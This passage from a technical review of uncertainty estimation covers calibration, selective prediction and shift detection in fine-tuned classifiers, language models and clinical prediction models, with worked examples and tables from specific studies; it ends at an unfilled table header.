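Lechuga López and colleagues tested their version of the prior on predicting whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Their starting model, MedFuse, combines a chest X-ray with measurements from the first 48 hours of the stay. They gave it standard training on the mortality task, then continued with Bayesian training. Because both stages used the same task, the study is a good test of the prior but not of fine-tuning a general foundation model for a new task.

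The training set had 4,485 pairs of X-rays and records, and the test set had 1,242. The researchers made the context set by corrupting the training pairs. They added noise to the measurements, reversed them in time or removed their beginning, and they cropped, flipped, blurred or inverted the X-rays. They also included 862 pairs in which the X-ray and the record were an unusually poor match, according to a separate model.

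They compared this context prior with the original network and with a Bayesian network that had an ordinary prior. The comparison with the Bayesian network is fairer because it separates the effect of the context inputs from that of Bayesian training. The table covers four versions of the task, which differ in how far ahead the model predicts.

| Prediction | Measure | Original network | Bayesian, ordinary prior | Bayesian, context prior |
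|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Selective AUROC | 0.659 | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| | ECE | 3.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 3 months | Selective AUROC | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.683 |
| | ECE | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 6 months | Selective AUROC | 0.544 | 0.563 | 0.683 |
| | ECE | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 year | Selective AUROC | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.661 |
| | ECE | 2.1% | 5.4% | 2.4% |

On all four tasks, the context prior had a much better selective AUROC than the original network but a worse ECE. Most of the loss in calibration came from the switch to Bayesian training. The context prior's ECE was lower than the ordinary prior's on two tasks and slightly higher on the other two. These differences are uncertain. The ordinary prior's ECE at one year had a standard error of 2.3 percentage points over five runs.

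The temperature scaling results agree with the theory for two classes. On the three-month, six-month and one-year tasks, temperature scaling left both the ordinary and the selective AUROC exactly unchanged, while ECE rose on the three-month task and fell on the other two.

Most of the prior's benefit came from corrupted inputs. On the 48-hour task, corrupted inputs alone raised selective AUROC from 0.711 to 0.841, while mismatched pairs alone raised it to 0.749. The prior did not help a model that used only X-rays, whose selective AUROC stayed at 0.57.

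In another experiment, training MedFuse further on the training examples with the highest loss reduced its ordinary AUROC to 0.233, meaning it usually gave patients who survived a higher risk than patients who died. Training the model to be uncertain about the hardest 20 percent of examples, by using them as context inputs, instead gave an AUROC of 0.821 and a selective AUROC of 0.790.

### Problems with selective AUROC

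To compute selective AUROC, which differs from correctness AUROC, Lechuga López and colleagues reject the most uncertain patients and measure how well predicted risk separates the remaining patients who died from those who survived. They repeat this for rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent and average the results. At 99 percent, only about 12 test patients remain, but that result has the same weight in the average as the others.

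Abstaining made the original network worse by this measure. On the 48-hour task, its AUROC was 0.819 over all patients, but its average AUROC over the rejection rates was 0.659. A likely reason is that its most confident predictions were mostly for patients at very low risk, as Fisch and colleagues found in lung scans, and such patients are hard to rank against one another.

A model can therefore improve its selective AUROC by predicting higher risks for everyone. In the following example, one model gives 100 patients their correct risks, and another adds 1.5 to each patient's log-odds of death.

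| Group | Patients | Deaths | Correct risk | Raised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Middle risk | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| High risk | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Both models rank the patients in the same order of risk, so both have an AUROC of 0.83 over all patients. But uncertainty is highest for risks near 0.5, and the two models assign those risks to different patients. If each model rejects its 20 most uncertain patients, the model with correct risks rejects the high-risk group, while the other rejects the middle group.

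| | Correct risks | Raised risks |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of predicted risk, all patients | 0 | 0.21 |
| AUROC for death, 80 accepted patients | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Error rate, 80 accepted patients | 11% | 14% |

The model with raised risks has a much better selective AUROC, even though it is badly calibrated and makes more errors among the patients it accepts.

The context prior could have a milder effect of the same kind, because it pulls predictions on context inputs towards a 50 percent risk of death. This can't explain the whole improvement on the 48-hour task, because ordinary AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.835, and raising every patient's log-odds equally would have left it unchanged. The Brier score also improved slightly on that task, from 0.102 to 0.100, but it stayed the same or got worse on the others.

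A comparison of three ordinary networks adds to the concern. On the 48-hour task, DrFuse had a higher selective AUROC than MedFuse (0.785 versus 0.659), although their ordinary AUROCs were almost equal. DrFuse also had by far the worst ECE, at 8.9 percent. Lechuga López and colleagues did not report correctness AUROC or the error rate among accepted patients, which would show whether the context prior helps to avoid wrong predictions. They also did not test shift detection, although corrupted inputs made up most of their context set.

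### Bayesian adapters

A Bayesian adapter applies the same kind of averaging to a much smaller set of weights. Suppose two inputs both have average log-odds of 4, a confidence of 0.98. If the standard deviation of the log-odds across draws of the adapter's weights is 0.5 for one input and 4 for the other, the averaged confidence stays at about 0.98 for the first and falls to about 0.82 for the second. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can separate inputs that had the same confidence. It helps selective prediction if the draws disagree more when the model is wrong, and shift detection if they disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

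Most of the reported results concern calibration. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) replaced AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with IVON, which learns a distribution over the adapter's weights. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, this improved accuracy by 2.8 percent and expected calibration error (ECE) by 4.6 percent, with little extra computation. Neither figure measures whether the model got better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

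Bayesian adapters normally use the same distribution of weights for every input. *C-LoRA* (2025) adds a small network that computes a different distribution for each one. It also changes the training objective to include one KL term per example, so the combined effect of these terms grows with N, the number of examples. Ordinary variational training balances a single KL term against the fit to all N examples, so the prior matters less as N grows.

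The method concentrates on aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the label that remains when the input is known. Modeling epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights, requires an extra prior on parts of the model. This matters for the choice of test, because a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should help a model that follows Chow's rule abstain on ambiguous texts, but there is no particular reason to expect it to improve detection of texts from outside the task.

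Ensembles of adapters offer another way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trained several adapters for Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on each of three sets of multiple-choice questions. All the members of an ensemble share the original model, so adding another requires little extra memory. The analysis uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, and mutual information:

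mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose two ensemble members answer a question with two options. If both give each option a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If one gives 0.99 to the first option and the other gives 0.99 to the second, the average prediction is the same, but the mutual information is 0.64. Maximum softmax probability is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous question from disagreement between the members.

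Mucsányi and colleagues compared pairs of uncertainty estimates on ImageNet and found that the separation is less clean in practice. The *LoRA ensembles* study used its measures mainly to examine what the models learned and retained during fine-tuning, and found that they unexpectedly kept acquired knowledge even while overfitting. The clearest evidence on selective prediction with such ensembles comes from Rabanser and Papernot's preliminary test on Gemma 3, in which an ensemble of five adapters lowered both ECE and the gap to a perfect ranking.

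### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP can classify photographs without fine-tuning by comparing a photograph's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It multiplies each similarity by about 100 to get a logit. Similarities of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.27 for "cat" become logits of 30 and 27, which give a confidence of 0.95 in "dog". If the similarity for "dog" falls to 0.29, the confidence falls to 0.88. Small changes to the embeddings during fine-tuning can therefore change the model's confidence substantially.

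Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to weaken a foundation model's accuracy on images unlike those in the new training set. "Robust" fine-tuning methods aim to preserve accuracy under this kind of shift. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* found that existing robust methods made ECE worse. Accuracy under shift and calibration are therefore separate goals here too, and a developer who tested only accuracy would not notice that calibration had worsened.

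To reduce overfitting, *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* uses a prior centred on the pretrained model's logits. Fine-tuning then moves away from those logits only if the training data provide evidence for doing so. On inputs far from the training data, this prior favours the pretrained model's predictions, whereas Rudner and colleagues' prior favours uncertainty.

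Whether it is better to keep CLIP's original confidence or use a prior that favours uncertainty depends on the kind of shift. If CLIP already recognizes a drawing of a dog, keeping its original confidence preserves a correct answer, and a prior that favours uncertainty about drawings could make the system withhold that answer. But if the task is to identify dog breeds and the photograph shows a coyote, CLIP's original logits may strongly favour one breed, and uncertainty is the better response.

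### Calibration after a shift

In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods for image classifiers under distribution shift and found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Corrections fitted with a small amount of data unrelated to the task worked best under shift. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on images similar to the training data.

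A correction that uses only the confidence score may be unable to avoid this trade-off. Suppose a classifier gives the same confidence to familiar and shifted images but is right on 90 percent of the familiar ones and 75 percent of the shifted ones. Correcting that confidence to 0.90 makes it 0.15 too high for the shifted images, and correcting it to 0.75 makes it 0.15 too low for the familiar ones. Any value in between is wrong for both. To be calibrated on both kinds of image, the classifier needs a signal that distinguishes them, which is a form of shift detection.

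In 2022, Tran and colleagues introduced Plex, the most ambitious earlier attempt to improve all three properties at once. They extended large pretrained models for images and text, and tested them on ten types of task using more than 40 datasets. They wanted a single model that would be reliable on all of these tasks without separate tuning for each. Such a broad test makes it harder for a method to look good by doing well on one benchmark. It doesn't by itself show that calibration, selective prediction and shift detection improved equally, because a two-point gain in ECE and a two-point gain in shift AUROC have no common scale.

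Most studies of fine-tuned classifiers are much narrower than Plex, and calibration is the property they report most often. A dash in the table means that the property is not among a study's main results.

| Study | Calibration | Selective prediction | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Rudner and colleagues | Improved | Improved | Improved for semantic shift |
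| Lechuga López and colleagues | Worse ECE than the original network | Better selective AUROC | — |
| Rabanser and Papernot, ensembles of Gemma 3 adapters | Improved | Improved | — |
| Estienne and colleagues | Better cross-entropy, which also reflects ranking | — | — |
| *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* | Improved | — | — |
| *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* | Worse with existing robust methods | — | — |
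| Roschewitz and colleagues | Better than training from scratch | — | — |

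## Language models that can decline to answer

A fine-tuned classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model that writes its own answers can word one right answer in many ways, or write "I don't know". To measure its reliability, a developer needs a confidence score that works for free text and a grader that decides whether the text is right.

### Sources of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product penalizes long answers, so a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.95 for each token scores only 0.60. It also understates confidence when an answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.4, neither text scores above 0.5, although the model puts 0.9 on Paris. Rabanser and Papernot avoided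 both problems by scoring only the first token of multiple-choice answers, but they note that researchers haven't fully agreed on how to turn the probability of a longer text into a score for abstaining.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps usually contain the answer already, so the final tokens get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason answer probabilities were badly inflated in their experiments.

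Agreement between samples is a second source of confidence. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven answers mean the same thing, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and then measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Different wordings of the same answer therefore count as agreement, but the method multiplies the computation by the number of samples. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a common misconception.

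A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal features and predicts whether the answer is right. A developer can also train a second language model to make the same prediction from the question and answer. Both need a set of graded answers to train on.

The simplest source of a confidence score is a percentage the model states in its reply. Stated percentages tend to cluster at a few round values, as GPT-5.2's do. If half of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 95%, no threshold can accept some of them and reject the others.

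More complex methods do not always make a model better at deciding when to abstain. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared maximum softmax probability with Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing and several trained predictors of correctness. They tested BERT-base, a small model by today's standards, on 17 datasets that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, spotting duplicate questions or finding answers in a passage. None of the other methods consistently and considerably beat maximum softmax probability.

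Monte Carlo dropout lowered AURC by an average of only 0.28 points on familiar sentence pairs, but raised it by about 1.75 points on duplicate questions designed to mislead the model. One trained predictor did better on a set of dialogue sentences because it had access to the label the model had chosen. The model was right on 94 percent of its "entailment" labels but only 76 percent of its "neutral" ones, and the predictor learned to rate the neutral ones as less reliable. Varshney and colleagues measured only AURC, so their results don't cover calibration or shift detection.

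### Grading free text

A grader's mistakes affect every metric. An exact-match grader rejects "USA" if the reference answer is "United States". Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on every answer and is right 80 percent of the time, but the grader rejects one right answer in ten. Measured accuracy falls to 0.72, and the model gets an ECE of 0.08 even though it is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gave 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.1 to all its wrong ones, the same grader would lower its correctness AUROC from 1 to 0.86. Language-model graders handle different wordings better, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn that they sometimes accept wrong answers that are convincing bluffs.

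When a grader marks the answers, calibration means that the grader accepts a share p of the answers given with confidence p. For selective prediction, a developer can apply a threshold to a confidence score, and a test then gives a whole risk-coverage curve. If the model itself declines by writing "I don't know", the test gives only one point on that curve and no correctness AUROC.

Two models that differ in both coverage and selective risk sometimes can't be ranked without knowing the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose one model answers 70 percent of questions with a selective risk of 10 percent, and another answers 60 percent with a selective risk of 8 percent. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, the average penalties are 0.100 and 0.088, so the second model is better. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.5 instead, the averages are 0.220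 and 0.248, so the first model is better.

### Inputs outside the task

Shift detection is the hardest of the three properties to carry over to these models, because it is no longer clear which inputs are unfamiliar. A network trained only on CIFAR-10's ten classes has never seen a photograph of a house number, but a model trained on much of the internet probably has. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, argue that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has blurred, but that two practical problems remain: an image may be too ambiguous to classify, or it may fall outside the categories that the prompt allows.

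The second problem depends on the prompt as well as the image. The picture of a house number is out of place if the prompt is to choose one of CIFAR-10's classes, but not if the prompt is to read the digits. A familiarity score computed from the image alone would be the same for both prompts.

Wang and Nalisnick tested models that take images and text, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o mini. They added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and asked the models to sort them into CIFAR-10's ten classes. Accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then added a sentence to the prompt that allowed the answer "unknown" for ambiguous images. The models rejected more images as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher than without the option. This option also let models reject clean images from outside the ten classes.

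The same instruction worked badly in specialized fields because the models lacked the knowledge to tell, for example, when a picture of a galaxy was ambiguous. Wang and Nalisnick found a similar limit when they used agreement between samples, which can reflect only the ambiguity that a model can recognize. Qwen 2.5 wrote varied captions for a noisy photograph and consistent ones for the clean original. But its captions were all alike for a galaxy when human annotators disagreed about whether it had spiral arms.

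These tests measured accuracy on the inputs the model did not reject and the precision and recall of its rejections. A model that outputs only a class or "unknown" gives no probability to check for calibration.

For text, Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, built familiarity into the confidence score itself. The method trains a new output layer on a language model's internal features and replaces softmax with

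confidence in class k = (2 + m)^(d × z(k)) / [sum over all classes j of (2 + m)^(d × z(j))]

Here z(k) is the logit for class k. To find m, the method lists the training examples from nearest to farthest and counts how many in a row the model classified correctly with the same label as the new text. The number d runs from 1, for a text very close to a training example, to 0, for one farther away than any text in a held-out set.

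Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and 0. With m = 18 and d = 1, the confidence is 0.998. It falls to 0.80 if the nearest training example doesn't match, so that m = 0, and to 0.82 if m stays at 18 but the text is farther away, with d = 0.25. At d = 0, the confidence is 0.50 whatever the logits. The full method answers only in a region where held-out examples indicate an accuracy of at least 95 percent for each class.

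Schmaltz trained the layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on other reviews and on social media posts. A separate version judged whether statements were true and was tested on statements written by a language model. The table gives the results for Phi-3.5-mini, an open-weight model with 3.8 billion parameters. The first three methods answer when their confidence is at least 0.95.

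| Method | Reviews: answered, accuracy | Posts: answered, accuracy | Statements: answered, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, softmax | 98%, 0.93 | 96%, 0.78 | 97%, 0.84 |
| Original model, temperature scaling | 90%, 0.95 | 79%, 0.84 | 76%, 0.88 |
| New output layer, softmax | 84%, 0.99 | 9%, 0.85 | 41%, 0.87 |
| New output layer, Schmaltz's rule | 68%, 0.99 | 1%, 1.00 | 12%, 1.00 |

Only Schmaltz's rule kept accuracy above 95 percent on all three tests, but it answered very little after a shift. It answered about 29 of the 245 statements, and 29 right answers in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that accuracy is above 90 percent. It also rejected 99 percent of the posts. The posts are a covariate shift, since each still has a right answer, and the original model classified about three quarters of them correctly, so the rule withheld many right answers.

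The methods also answered different shares of the texts, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, a Bayesian output layer answered 12 percent of the posts with an accuracy of 0.96, while Schmaltz's rule answered 2 percent with an accuracy of 0.95. But the Bayesian layer failed Schmaltz's stricter test because only 79 percent of its "negative" answers were right.

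As a shift detector, Schmaltz's rule flagged 99 percent of the posts and 32 percent of the ordinary reviews in the Phi-3.5-mini test. The same output layer with softmax flagged 91 percent of the posts and 16 percent of the reviews. Each result is a single operating point, so telling which score better separates posts from reviews would require a shift AUROC.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning

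Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that this further training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions with options A to D, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but reinforcement learning made the match worse. The report's charts plotted confidence against accuracy, so they don't show whether the model also got worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

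Damani and colleagues measured both properties. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns as little as an error. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence c as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

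Here y is the ordinary reward. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is c = p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule but lacks this property. Its expected reward for an honest confidence is p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5 but 0 at p = 0. A model would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with zero confidence, than one with an even chance of being right. The expected reward is positive only when p is above about 0.65.

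Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. The table compares sources of confidence on test questions of the same kind. AUGRC is calculated from the published accuracy and AUROC.

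| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Correctness AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated percentage | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary reward, second language model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.148 |
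| Calibration reward, stated percentage | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.145 |

After ordinary training, the stated percentages were no more useful than writing "100 percent" after every answer, which would give exactly the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The calibration reward corrected the percentages with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also made them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

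Token probability had one of the worst expected calibration errors (ECEs) but ranked the answers best. A developer who only needed to know when the model should abstain would choose it, although the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. A strictly increasing correction could lower its ECE without changing the order of the answers, but Damani and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

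Judging by the Brier scores, most of the improvement seems to have come from getting the average confidence right. Giving every answer a confidence of 63 percent would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.233, slightly better than the probe's 0.24. The calibration reward lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, which is only about 0.02 better than using that constant confidence.

No source of confidence ranked answers best on every task. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, token probability had an AUROC of 0.52 on mathematical questions, barely better than chance. The second language model reached 0.78 and the calibration reward 0.67. A short stage of training on written examples before the reinforcement learning raised the calibration reward's AUROC to 0.78, but average accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent.

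The calibration reward did better than the alternatives on unfamiliar tasks. Over six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA averaged an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 or less for the other sources. Its average ECE was 0.21, which was better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues did not test shift detection, which would measure whether confidence could distinguish the new datasets from HotpotQA.

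They also separated the effect of the reward from that of asking the model to write about its uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to do so lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing about its uncertainty, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

One check for overconfidence doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to at most 1, so a higher sum shows overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the sums for the model trained with the calibration reward were close to 1, but on other datasets they often exceeded 1.

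Training can also target abstention directly. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning, so that the model improves on the questions it chooses to answer. They report significantly better abstention than standard baselines, with high accuracy, on general trivia, common-sense questions and medical concepts. They emphasize gains in the balance between coverage and usefulness, which a model can improve without becoming better calibrated.

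### Why models guess

A model can invent facts even if its probabilities are well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves lower bounds on how often this happens. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know".

Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| texts in them. The classifier labels a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If half of the test texts are valid and half are random errors, then

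generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The term δ measures a weak kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own texts that pass the 1/|E| threshold and the share of training texts that do. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because rescaling the probabilities on one side of the threshold would lower the training loss if δ were large.

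Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of the test. Since no date passes the threshold, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random.

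Facts that appear only once in the training data are hard to learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts (35 + 6 × ln N) / √N from this minimum to allow for chance, where N is the number of training examples. The allowance is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the minimum is informative only for large datasets.

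A system with accurate confidence scores does not have to make things up. In the birthday example, the model gives its date a probability of 1/365 and is right one time in 365. A system that used this probability as a confidence score would decline to answer. The errors are unavoidable only if the model must generate text at the rates given by its learned probabilities. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never invents anything, but its δ is large because it gives that response far more often than the response appears in its training text.

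"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing after pretraining because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine use this grading, and the tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know".

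Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 right. Ordinary grading gives the guesser 68 points and the abstainer 60, although the guesser made 32 errors and the abstainer none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

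p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the proposal amounts to writing Chow's rule into the prompt. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the guesser's score falls to 36, while the abstainer keeps its 60. At t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points and the guesser ends up at −28. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

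Grading of this kind could test calibration and selective prediction together. A researcher could ask the same question with several targets and use the highest target at which the model still answered as its confidence score. Comparing those scores with the graded answers would give an ECE and a correctness AUROC, even for a model that never outputs a percentage.

### Three reasons to decline

A language model may decline to answer because it is likely to be wrong, because the question has no answer, or because its developer's policy forbids answering.

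| Reason | Example | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is probably wrong | The birthday of a little-known person | How likely the model is to be right |
| The question has no answer | The name of the first woman to walk on the Moon | Whether the question makes a false assumption or leaves out something essential |
| Policy forbids an answer | A private person's home address | The rule, whatever the model knows |

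A confidence score designed to detect when a model doesn't know the answer can fail when the question has a false premise. For example, a model asked to name the first woman to walk on the Moon can be almost certain that no woman has done so. The best reply corrects the question, and the model should give it with high confidence. A test has to specify whether such a correction counts as an abstention or a right answer, because the choice affects both coverage and accuracy.

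*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets. The questions had unknown answers, left out necessary details, made false assumptions, asked for subjective judgements or depended on outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

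Binary rewards may explain part of that decline. If all the problems in training have a solution, a model is never rewarded for concluding that one doesn't. However, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. A probe might therefore detect unsolvable problems even though the model's written answers don't indicate this.

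Most experiments that retrain a model or examine its internal features use fairly small open models. Damani and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models hallucinate instead of abstaining, covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion. Effects may differ in size in the largest commercial systems, although Kirichenko and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that scale alone will solve the problem.

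Refusals required by policy need a separate test. A model that withholds a home address may be able to give it correctly, so a high probability of being right is no reason to answer. In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty applies to answering at all, and a correct answer may do more harm than a wrong one. None of AbstentionBench's five kinds of question calls for this type of refusal.

Counting all refusals together can hide serious faults. Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions, of which 80 are ordinary, 10 have no answer and 10 are forbidden by policy. Each system declines 20, so both have a coverage of 80 percent. But one declines exactly the 20 questions it should, while the other declines 20 ordinary questions, invents answers to the 10 that have none and answers the 10 forbidden ones.

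## Studies in hospitals, earth observation and monitoring

When a hospital's model declines a case, a doctor has to review it, whereas the user of a language model can look elsewhere for an answer. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile in a hospital only if the declined cases contain many of the model's mistakes.

### Intensive care, condition by condition

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used stored records to predict, separately for each of 25 conditions, whether a patient had it during a stay in intensive care. They did not deploy a system. One network used only the measurements in the patient's record, another used only the chest X-ray, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two.

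All five networks performed worse with abstention, as measured by selective AUROC, which averages the AUROC for a condition over many rejection rates. MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.739 over all patients and a selective AUROC of 0.705. The network that read only measurements went from 0.681 to 0.625. MedFuse had the best selective AUROC of the five, although Lechuga López and colleagues write that combining the two kinds of data substantially degrades selective prediction.

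MedFuse's ECE averaged only 2.08 percent over the 25 conditions. But when the researchers computed ECE separately for patients with and without each condition, it was far higher for the patients who had the condition.

| Condition | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition | ECE, patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute renal failure | 2.3% | 24.9% | 10.0% |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 3.5% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
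| Other upper respiratory disease | 0.7% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 25 | 2.1% | 49.2% | 8.9% |

They interpret the large values as severe overconfidence that the ordinary ECE hides. But even a perfectly calibrated model gets such values for a rare condition. Suppose 6 percent of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 6 percent risk. It predicts "no" with 94 percent confidence and is right 94 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero. Among the patients who have the condition, its confidence is still 94 percent but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 94 percent. Among the others, its accuracy is 100 percent, so its ECE is 6 percent. These values are close to MedFuse's for upper respiratory disease. Calibration concerns what a doctor can expect before knowing the diagnosis, so ECE computed separately for patients with and without the condition doesn't measure it.

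The danger to patients comes from the rule for abstaining. A rule that refers only low-confidence answers will never refer a patient with a 6 percent risk, because the model gives "no" a probability of 94 percent. If missing the condition counts as 1 unit of harm and a review that would catch it counts as 0.05, a doctor should review every patient whose risk is above 5 percent, including this one.

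Across the 25 conditions, a higher ECE among patients with the condition was associated with worse selective performance in all three combined networks. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that calibration on the rarer class predicts whether abstaining will work. However, the rarity of a condition could explain much of this association. Rarity raises the ECE among patients with the condition even when the model is calibrated. It also lowers the area under the precision-recall curve, one of their two measures of selective performance, because random scores get an area equal to the condition's frequency.

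Lechuga López and colleagues also tried giving patients with rare conditions more weight in training. MedFuse's average selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, but its ordinary AUROC barely changed and its ECE more than doubled, to 4.88 percent. If a network fits its training data perfectly, multiplying the weight of positive cases by w adds ln(w) to every patient's log-odds. When w is 4.5, the increase is 1.5, the same as in the earlier example, where it improved selective AUROC but produced more errors among accepted patients. The higher average may therefore not mean safer abstention. The researchers also found that the gains for individual conditions were rarely significant.

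Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's ECE slightly, to 1.97 percent, and left its selective AUROC at 0.705, as one would expect for yes-or-no questions.

### Retinal screening on a second dataset

A model that abstains well at one hospital may not do so at another. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested this with two existing collections of retinal photographs, APTOS and DDR. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral to a specialist. Mardhani trained only a small last layer on top of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images that converted each photograph into 1,024 numbers.

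Two kinds of last layer matter most for the results. One is Bayesian and averages over plausible weights. The other, modelled on SNGP, is designed to become less certain as an image's features move away from the training data. The table shows how many patients with referable disease each model missed, before and after it deferred the most uncertain 20 percent of photographs to a human. The last column gives the number expected if it had deferred 20 percent at random.

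| Last layer | Trained on | Tested on | Missed, no deferral | Missed, 20% deferred | Expected with random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
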